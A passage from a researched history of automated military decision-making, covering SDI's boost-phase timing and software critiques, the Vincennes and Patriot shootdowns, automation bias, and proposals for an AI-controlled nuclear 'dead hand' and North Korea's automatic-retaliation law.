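Opponents of nuclear weapons did better in court when they could rely on a statute. In 1987 a court agreed to review whether the Air Force had followed environmental law in deploying the MX missile, although it would not review the decision to deploy it (Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). The following March, the court that had rejected Johnson's first appeal considered a complaint by residents about a network of radio towers designed to keep working through nuclear explosions. It held that their environmental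 complaint was not a political question, because they were not attacking defence policy itself (Environmental Law Reporter, *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge*, 1988). The residents still lost on the main point, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of a nuclear war. Johnson had no comparable statute. If Congress had set rules for a launch decision, a judge could have asked whether the military was following them without deciding whether the rules were wise.

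### The case for leaving it to Congress and the president

There are good reasons to think the courts were right to stay out. The Constitution does not specify how many minutes a president needs to exercise real judgement, and a judge who chose a number would have been making nuclear strategy. The effect of renouncing launch on warning also depended on how Soviet leaders would respond. Harold Brown and William Odom both had access to secret information and knew more than the judges would have, yet they disagreed about whether the option was worth having.

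An American court could also restrain only one side. The plaintiffs in *Pauling v. McNamara* (1964), who sued to stop nuclear tests, had tried to get around this. As an alternative to an immediate ban, they proposed an injunction that would take effect only if the Soviet Supreme Court issued a similar one. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case.

Congress, by contrast, can hold hearings, refuse funding and pass laws. It eventually passed a law to keep the missiles on alert, which suggests that a court ruling for Johnson might have gone against what most of Congress wanted.

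The weakness in this position is that Congress cannot supervise or meaningfully approve a procedure that the executive conceals. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and presidents kept that authority out of public debate for decades.

Johnson's claim about computers was also better suited to a court than his claim about declaring war. A judge would not have to predict Soviet behaviour or estimate warning times to decide whether the Constitution requires a person to order a nuclear launch. But the declassified American papers show no plan for a computer to give that order. A narrow ruling that a human must decide would therefore have left the existing procedure in place, in which the president had a few minutes to approve or reject a launch.

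## The Strategic Defense Initiative and interception without time for a human decision

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its first shots would have had to come before anyone could brief the president, whereas launch on warning gave him a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

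### Why the first shots had to come so early

The administration hoped to develop and deploy a non-nuclear defence within 20 to 30 years, according to *The President's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a State Department seminar paper from April 1985. Its several layers would attack missiles while their engines burned (the boost phase), then the warheads as they coasted through space and again as they fell.

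The boost phase was the most valuable layer. A missile's burning engines make it easy to find during this phase, and it still holds all its warheads, up to ten on the largest Soviet type. It then releases them along with decoys, so the later layers face far more targets. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1985) put the number of warheads in a full attack at up to 7,500. A defence that stopped 99 percent of that number would let 75 through.

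Borning wrote that the first layer would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, with virtually no chance for national leaders to decide anything. The table below shows the steps for a rocket interceptor in orbit. The burn times come from the Los Angeles Times commentary. The other figures are assumptions, including that the interceptor is 600 km from its target and flies at 6 km a second.

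| Seconds | Liquid-fuelled missile | Solid-fuelled missile | Fast-burning design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burn time | 300 | 180 | 50 |
| Detection | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Tracking | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Assigning a weapon | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Interceptor's flight | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Left for a person | 140 | 20 | −110 |

A laser beam arrives almost instantly but has to stay on each missile long enough to damage it. If that took five seconds per missile, one laser would need 50 seconds to destroy ten missiles, instead of 100. A person would then have 190 seconds to decide for the liquid-fuelled missiles and 70 for the solid-fuelled ones, but the fast-burning ones would still escape.

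A duty officer might be able to approve a shot in 140 seconds, although American warning crews have three minutes just to rate an alarm. With 20 seconds, the officer could press a button but check very little. The president could not take part in any of these cases, because staff reach him only at about minute nine. The Soviet Union could shorten the time further by building missiles that burned faster.

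Leaders could still have decided in advance when to switch the system on. That would have been a form of predelegation, to software instead of a commander. An officer might have stayed on the loop, but would have had very little time to intervene.

Some warnings about SDI were greatly exaggerated. Campbell (1985), in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, claimed that "Star Wars" technology would allow satellites in geostationary orbit to deliver nuclear warheads in four minutes and 20 seconds. Those satellites are nearly 36,000 km up, so the warheads would have to average about 138 km a second, some 12 times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

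### The nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear defence

At least one of the proposed weapons, the X-ray laser, was nuclear. A nuclear bomb would explode in space, and rods around it would turn part of the energy into beams aimed at missiles before the explosion destroyed the rods. The programme also studied other lasers and high-speed guns that did not need a nuclear explosion.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, so supporters of the X-ray laser suggested keeping it on submarines and launching it when an attack began. This left even less time to act, because the laser's rocket had to climb into space before the Soviet missiles' engines burned out. It also meant firing a nuclear weapon on warning, although the targets would have been missiles in flight.

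### The Senate hearing of April 1984

On 25 April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned three officials about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI): Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth; SDI's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson; and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The senators asked whether a person or a computer would decide to fire if the system had to attack missiles in the boost phase. The officials did not rule out leaving the decision to a computer.

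Senator Paul Tsongas asked, "Has anyone told the President that he's out of the decision-making process?" Keyworth answered, "I certainly haven't."

Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper suggested that technology might make it impossible for him to make one. Biden replied that this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

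Keyworth's answer does not prove that Reagan was unaware of the problem, since someone else could have told him. The officials could fairly say that nobody had designed the system yet. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), a study of the possible technologies, came out the same month. In an August talk recorded in MPR's *Minnesota Meeting* (1984), Abrahamson described the programme as research to give a future president or Congress an option. But further research could do little about the shortage of time, which came mostly from how long Soviet engines burned and how far away the weapons were.

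### Parnas's resignation

David Parnas resigned from SDI's advisory panel on computing on 28 June 1985, after attending its first meeting. He was one of nine members, each paid $1,000 a day. He had worked on military software for more than eight years, including the battle computer of the Navy's A-7 aircraft, and was still a Navy consultant. He told the New York Times that he did not object to weapons development in general (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*).

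Others raised similar doubts, including Jacky in an article in *The Atlantic* that June. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) says he believes it was the first article in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI.

With his resignation Parnas submitted eight short essays. The software would have to identify an attack, follow every missile, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons, and judge whether each shot had worked. The Pentagon's study team expected this to take 6 to 10 million lines of code, according to Borning. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave three main reasons for distrusting such a program:

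- **Unknown conditions.** Programmers have to make assumptions about the targets, but the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. Nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, or how much computing the battle would need.
- **No realistic test.** Even a small change to the software of a military aircraft requires ground tests and then flights in conditions close to battle, and errors still turn up in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test SDI.
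- **No repair in use.** Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought software became reliable only through such corrections, and a missile attack would be over before anyone could make them.

He also explained why software fails more often than other engineered systems. In a mechanical or analog electrical system, a small change in the input normally causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few conditions and rely on mathematics for the conditions in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one untested state can behave quite differently from its neighbours. Computer chips also have many states, but engineers can test one small circuit thoroughly and then copy it thousands of times, whereas programs rarely have such repetition.

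Designers can sometimes build a system that keeps working when parts of it fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack on SDI.

He did not expect artificial intelligence or programs that write programs to solve these problems. His doubts about automatic programming were based on the methods of 1985 and are now more dated than the rest of his argument. A better programmer, human or machine, would still have had to guess what the Soviet decoys looked like. Borning pointed out that mathematical proof has a similar limit. It shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification may leave something out.

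Commander James Offutt, who was responsible for this part of SDI, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming methods would not be reliable. He said SDI existed to find better ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide a realistic test. But a simulation would include only the decoys that programmers had thought of.

### Loosely coordinated battle stations

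The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, wrote in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the software was feasible if SDI chose the right design. It opposed a tightly coordinated system that depended on a central program and favoured loosely coordinated parts, such as battle stations that could detect and attack missiles largely by themselves. Each station would need a smaller program that engineers could test separately, and if one station failed, the others could keep fighting.

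This was a good reply to Parnas's worry about size. It did less to address unknown conditions, because stations running the same software could all misidentify the same decoy. Independent stations also waste shots, because several can fire at the same missile. If 1,000 missiles are in flight and the stations fire 1,000 shots that always hit, each aimed at a missile chosen at random, about 37 percent of the missiles would not be shot at. Reducing that to 1 percent would take about 4,600 shots. Sharing some information between stations would reduce the number of shots needed, but would restore part of the complexity that the panel wanted to remove.

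A loosely coordinated system also leaves less room for human control. An officer at a central command post can hold back a central program, but it is harder to see how that officer could intervene if hundreds of stations each fired independently.

The argument continued in a public debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which Jacky reported on for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would cause a catastrophic failure in a strategic defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected both this finding and the office's warning that Soviet jamming could easily disrupt communications.

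### Whether a mistaken interception is a small mistake

Besides failing in a real attack, the system might fire when there was no attack. *Budget Limits 'Star Wars,' Pentagon Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reports that on 30 October 1985 three computer scientists told a Senate subcommittee that critics were wrong to expect a software error, such as the accidental firing of a weapon, to set off a nuclear response. Fred Iklé, who had called launch on warning "accident prone" ten years earlier, testified in favour of the programme at the same hearing.

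Supporters argued that a mistaken interception would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike. This is mostly right. A non-nuclear interceptor fired at a false signal hits nothing, and even one that destroys a real rocket does not kill millions of people. It is therefore reasonable to let a machine fire interceptors in circumstances where it should never be able to launch a retaliatory strike.

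The lower cost also encourages designers to make the system fire more readily. Let p be the probability that a rocket is part of an attack, M the harm of letting an attacking missile through, and E the harm of destroying a harmless rocket. If a shot would certainly hit, firing is the better choice when

p > E ÷ (E + M).

If M is 1,000 times E, the system should fire whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1 percent. The Soviet Union launched about 100 space rockets a year in the mid-1980s, some with crews aboard, and also tested missiles. A system with a threshold this low would probably shoot at some of them. Air defences much simpler than SDI have killed people in aircraft misidentified as threats.

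Operators could avoid most of these mistakes by leaving the system off until a crisis, but then, like Perimeter, it would be running when a mistake was most dangerous.

Weapons that can destroy a missile from orbit can probably destroy satellites too. If they hit Soviet early-warning satellites by mistake during a crisis, commanders in Moscow might conclude that the United States was disabling their warning system before a first strike. The argument also does not really apply to the X-ray laser, which would have set off a nuclear explosion in space. A 1962 nuclear test high above the Pacific made streetlights fail in Hawaii, 800 miles away.

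### How the programme ended

By 1985 the administration had lowered its aims for SDI, describing it as a way to strengthen nuclear deterrence and expecting some missiles to get through. Time reported that after seven years of research it was clear that no system could provide an impenetrable shield. The programme had tested and discarded a great deal of technology, including the X-ray laser.

Attention had moved to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own sensors and computer. This resembled the loosely coordinated defence that the computing panel had wanted. In 1991 the House voted to eliminate Brilliant Pebbles and cut SDI's budget to $2.7 billion, while a Senate committee wanted $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Plan OKd by Senate Panel*. A year later the same committee voted to end nearly all research on future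 interceptors in space. Spring (1992) considered this a broken promise in *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*.

In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defense secretary, closed SDI and assigned its successor organisation to develop mainly ground-based defences. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and cost and immature weapons had weakened support as much as software had. SDI's failure therefore did not test Parnas's prediction. According to a later column in Communications of the ACM, his arguments were still valid for the missile defences of its time.

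### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a new missile defence of the United States, now called Golden Dome. The plans were to include many interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working before his term ended in January 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even if they only had to stop one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. In November 2025 the Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototypes.

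In its main contract for the programme, worth up to $151 billion, the Missile Defense Agency asks companies to use AI and machine learning in engineering work as well as weapons. The request does not give an AI system the decision to fire.

Rockets and satellites are much cheaper to launch than in the 1980s, which makes thousands of interceptors more affordable. But a solid-fuelled missile still burns for only about three minutes. In the table above, a person has 20 seconds to approve a shot at such a missile, and the interceptor has 100 seconds to fly 600 km. Giving the person 50 seconds would cut the interceptor's flight to 70 seconds and its reach to 420 km. Each interceptor would then cover about half the area, so the defence would need roughly twice as many in orbit. This gives planners who need to reduce the cost a reason to allow people less time to decide, or none.

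## Mistaken shootdowns by the Aegis and Patriot air defences

No country has ever fired a nuclear weapon in response to a warning of attack, but air-defence crews do fire on short warning, and some have killed people by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread data that were mostly correct and shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews relied on incorrect computer output and shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

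### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. It can track many aircraft at once, but people have to work out what kind they are. On 3 July the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters and was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend.

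The ship recorded its computer data on tape, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare that data with the crew's reports. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Aircraft's position in the computer | What the crew did or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
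| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire on the captain's decision |
| 06:53:45 | 15 miles, over 11,000 feet | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | 10 to 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
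| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The computer never showed the airliner descending or sending a military code. The military code appeared on a separate device that queries an aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies with an identifying number. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left the device's search area, which he had to move by hand, over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

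The altitude error is harder to explain. A crew member responsible for air information repeatedly announced, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. He told investigators he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit. The inquiry also considered the simpler possibility that someone had confused the aircraft's distance with its altitude. One crewman remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell.

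Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, while the ship turned so sharply that books fell off desks. Headquarters agreed to his plan to fire but had no time to verify his report. One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the crew continued to treat the aircraft as an F-14.

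The captain of USS Sides, another American ship about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. Two of his crew identified it as a civilian flight. Their task was easier because the airliner was not heading towards them and they were not in a gun battle.

### Whether correct information would have saved the airliner

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false reports of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that an attacker could send a civilian code, fly along a commercial route and still attack from 13,000 feet, so correct information would not have proved the aircraft harmless.

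If Crowe was right, the outcome depended heavily on the crew's initial assumptions. Local orders required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy, even though the Gulf had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. Under that rule, an airliner that did not answer the radio had almost no way to show that it was not an enemy. Crist ordered the rule corrected.

Crowe at first told the public, mistakenly, that the plane had been diving at more than 500 mph (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). After the inquiry, the government promised to change the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, but disciplined nobody (Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

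The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on what people told him. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. This argument usefully counters the tendency to blame the operators, but the Vincennes adviser could still have checked the altitude on his own console.

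In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each radar track by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, and checks for a transponder reply. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

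On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that combined to cause this:

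- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's transponder did not answer, probably because of a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
- The battery could have checked a second code that all coalition aircraft used, but its equipment did not have the codes loaded.
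- Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

The Patriot crew had also trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). An operator approved the shot, but had little basis for rejecting the computer's classification.

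On 24 March an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared this kind of attack from the enemy.

On 2 April a Patriot battery reported an American F/A-18 near Karbala as an Iraqi missile, and its command centre plotted the aircraft as one. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, each report made the others involved more confident that the missile was real. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the second report added much less evidence than an independent sensor would have.

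Accounts differ on whether anyone then chose to fire. The official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, indicates that the command centre believed it had to launch quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former soldier, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that officers only wanted the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and killed the pilot. If Scharre is right, the officers did not realise that their order would cause a launch.

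The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down only two of the aircraft. But of these 11 targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, 18 percent were friendly. Even a very low error rate produces a high share of mistaken engagements when real attacks are this rare.

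The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training, and it also wanted better communications. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed an identification system that had performed badly in many exercises.

### How supervisors lose the skill to overrule

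More operator control helps only if the operators can use it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) examines this problem. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. After the shootdowns, he investigated the crews' performance.

Hawley argues that automating a task makes the remaining human job harder in some ways. The operator no longer classifies tracks, so he gets little practice at it and does not build his own picture of the sky. He spends most of his time watching a screen where little happens, which people do badly. The computer is usually right, so he rarely has to reject its answer. When it makes a serious mistake, he has to notice, work out what is really there and intervene, all within seconds. This takes more expertise than routine operation, but Patriot training relied heavily on set drills. In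 Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, even if official procedure puts a human in control.

Experiments have found similar behaviour. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with a computer that alerted them to problems. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 percent of the events they had to catch. Those with it responded correctly to only 59 percent of the events it missed. They also followed its wrong recommendations about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

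Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military task in "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could then change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

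Slight familiarity may therefore be worse than none, which fits Hawley's concern about brief training. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, so the experiment is stronger evidence that trust depends on knowledge than of how often a trained crew would accept a wrong classification.

Unlike the Patriot crews, who relied too much on their computer, the Vincennes crew trusted each other over a computer that was right. Telling crews to rely more on the machine would have helped on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crews needed to rely on it less. None of the crews had a quick way to tell whether they were trusting the computer too much or too little.

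### Attacks that leave no time for people

The main argument for automation is that some missiles arrive too quickly for people to respond. Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf by pointing to Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, whose flight time he described as "a matter of seconds". A missile flying at 900 metres a second just above the waves might appear on a ship's radar 30 km away and hit 33 seconds later. If ten arrived together, an officer would have about three seconds for each.

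Waiting can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired back, and the Vincennes crew had the attack in mind a year later.

The threshold for firing the Strategic Defense Initiative's interceptors, E ÷ (E + M), also works for a ship if E is the number of deaths from a mistaken shot and M is the number from a real attack that gets through. If a mistaken shot would kill 290 people on an airliner and a real attack would kill 37 people on the ship, the chance of a real attack would have to be above 89 percent to justify firing. If the attack would kill a crew of 400, the threshold falls to 42 percent. This calculation ignores a captain's special duty to his own crew, but it explains why a reasonable officer might fire while quite unsure.

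Automatic firing is easiest to defend when a system fires only at fast missiles, in a place where nothing friendly looks like one. It is harder to defend when the software has to tell a missile from a descending jet, which Patriot failed to do.

### How far this applies to nuclear decisions

The case for firing quickly is much weaker for nuclear retaliation than for missile defence. An interceptor can save the people a missile would have killed, but a retaliatory strike cannot, and a country with submarines at sea can delay its retaliation. The argument that a ship's defences must be automatic to react in time therefore does not justify automatic retaliation.

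The human errors carry over better to nuclear launch decisions. American officers dismissed the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 in peacetime, when few of them expected an attack. The Vincennes crew had intelligence warnings and were already in a fight, and they mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. People in a nuclear crisis would probably interpret an ambiguous warning more as the Vincennes crew did. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, about half the seven minutes that Blair's timetable gives a president.

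Nuclear warning has some protections that these crews lacked. The American rule, for example, is that two different kinds of sensor must detect an attack, whereas the two Patriot batteries repeated each other's mistake. But extra command posts help only if they have their own information, which the headquarters that approved Rogers's plan did not have.

Unlike nuclear forces, air-defence forces can also learn from real engagements. Patriot batteries engaged false targets early in the 1991 Gulf War, but the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* found no evidence that they did so after 23 January, presumably because of equipment and software fixes. Nuclear warning crews do, however, get regular practice at dismissing irrelevant signals. If software took over that sorting and passed on only the alarms it classed as serious, Hawley's findings suggest that the crews would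 gradually become worse at recognising a false one.

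## Calls for automatic retaliation since 2019 and North Korea's law

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an artificial intelligence system that would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, choose a response and order it. The United States has not built the system they proposed. Three years after the proposal, North Korea passed a law requiring an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law probably refers to orders prepared in advance rather than to a machine. Two political scientists have since tested whether people find an automated nuclear threat more believable than one a leader would have to carry out.

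### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that new Russian and Chinese weapons are shortening the president's decision time to the point where it may be impossible to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take indirect routes to avoid radar. Hypersonic cruise missiles fly at five times the speed of sound, and a RAND engineer they quote thought one might hit its target six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on an intercontinental missile, then manoeuvre through the atmosphere at close to 20 times the speed of sound, and this manoeuvring can hide their target until the last seconds.

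Under the proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI system would detect an attack, select the response the president had approved for it, and direct the forces to carry it out. This goes further than Perimeter, where officers in a bunker probably made the final decision. The president would make no decision once an attack began, so the proposal amounts to predelegation to software.

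Lowther and McGiffin also describe three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence about enemy preparations and strike first. Or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries' borders to put them under the same pressure and persuade them to agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin explain the 1987 INF Treaty this way. They do not insist on the AI option, and say their main concern is that existing plans ignore the loss of time to respond.

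Their claims for AI are also more modest than the headline. They call it "no panacea" and point out that nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly, as a program does to learn the board game Go. They think AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a planned option, which might ease the time pressure "to a small degree". The article therefore proposes both an AI adviser and a system that gives the launch order. The second proposal attracted the attention. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as giving AI control over the launch button.

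Lowther and McGiffin later wrote about the subject again in "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites both articles for the argument that the United States needs such a system to deter nuclear attacks.

### How much time automation would save

The three kinds of weapon cause different problems, and a faster decision helps with only some of them. A stealthy cruise missile is fairly slow, but it is dangerous because it may not be detected, and a computer cannot respond to an attack that its sensors have missed.

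A glide vehicle travelling at 20 times the speed of sound covers about 6 km a second, slightly less than an ordinary intercontinental warhead. Satellites should detect the launch of its rocket as usual, but radars would detect the vehicle later than an ordinary warhead because it flies lower. Automation cannot make radar confirmation come sooner. An automated system could save time by firing without that confirmation, but this would remove one of the main protections against false alarms.

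The hypersonic cruise missile leaves very little time to respond, but it would have to be launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near its target, because at about 1.5 km a second it covers only 540 km in six minutes. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles have posed much the same problem since the Cold War.

### Submarines and false warnings

O'Brien (2019) answered Lowther and McGiffin within a month in *Whither Skynet?*, arguing that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

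One argument against automatic retaliation is that American submarines can already retaliate without hurrying. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on surviving forces means accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. But automatic retaliation could save those people only by deterring the attack, which requires an attacker to expect retaliation, though not necessarily within minutes.

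Submarines do not entirely solve the problem of a decapitation strike, because their crews still need an order. This is the better argument for some kind of dead hand. But solving this problem requires only a way to pass on authority after the leaders are dead, not a computer that judges an incoming attack and chooses a response. Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter both relied on people to receive that authority.

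The other objection is that false warnings become more dangerous when no person has to judge them real before a launch. In an average year almost every serious warning would be false. In 1979 and 1980, officers prevented escalation by noticing that the data made no sense. An AI system might learn to make similar checks, but its designers would have no data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

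Biased data could also mislead it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it information that tended to confirm their fears, and the results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

An enemy might also tamper with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

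AI could still make warning more accurate, a possibility Schwartz and Horowitz take seriously. It might recognise false alarms faster than a duty crew and catch attacks that a crew would miss. But better warning would also help a president who makes the decision, so it is not a reason to take the decision away from the president. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI can strengthen nuclear stability, want to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons.

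### North Korea's law of September 2022

North Korea enacted its law on 8 September 2022. Under the law, if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands the country's nuclear weapons, North Korea must respond with a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following an operation plan that it has drawn up beforehand.

This threshold is lower than Perimeter's because the clause does not require the attack to be nuclear or to have succeeded. A conventional missile aimed at Kim Jong Un's bunker could meet it. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on important targets is imminent.

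The clause is meant to deter a decapitation strike by showing that killing the leadership would not stop a nuclear response, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. South Korea openly plans for strikes on North Korea's leaders and, under a concept called Kill Chain, on its missile launchers. North Korea had an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). If only Kim can order their use, killing him might disable all of them.

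North Korea published its threat, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Publishing it makes sense if the purpose is deterrence. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, noted that setting out the conditions for a pre-emptive strike makes the country's intentions clearer. She also thought that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable.

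#### Whether "automatic" means a machine

The law gives Kim "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and sets up a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about them. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) takes this as a sign that humans would be in the loop. The law does not mention computers or sensors.

The article is by researchers who had just finished studying how North Korea might organise its nuclear command. It says Kim would probably give commanders a prepared or pre-recorded order if he feared that an attack was about to cut him off. The order would specify which weapons to launch, from which sites and at which targets. Kim might keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, and have crews assemble and disperse them only in a crisis. Those who survived the attack would then carry out the plan without reconsidering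 it.

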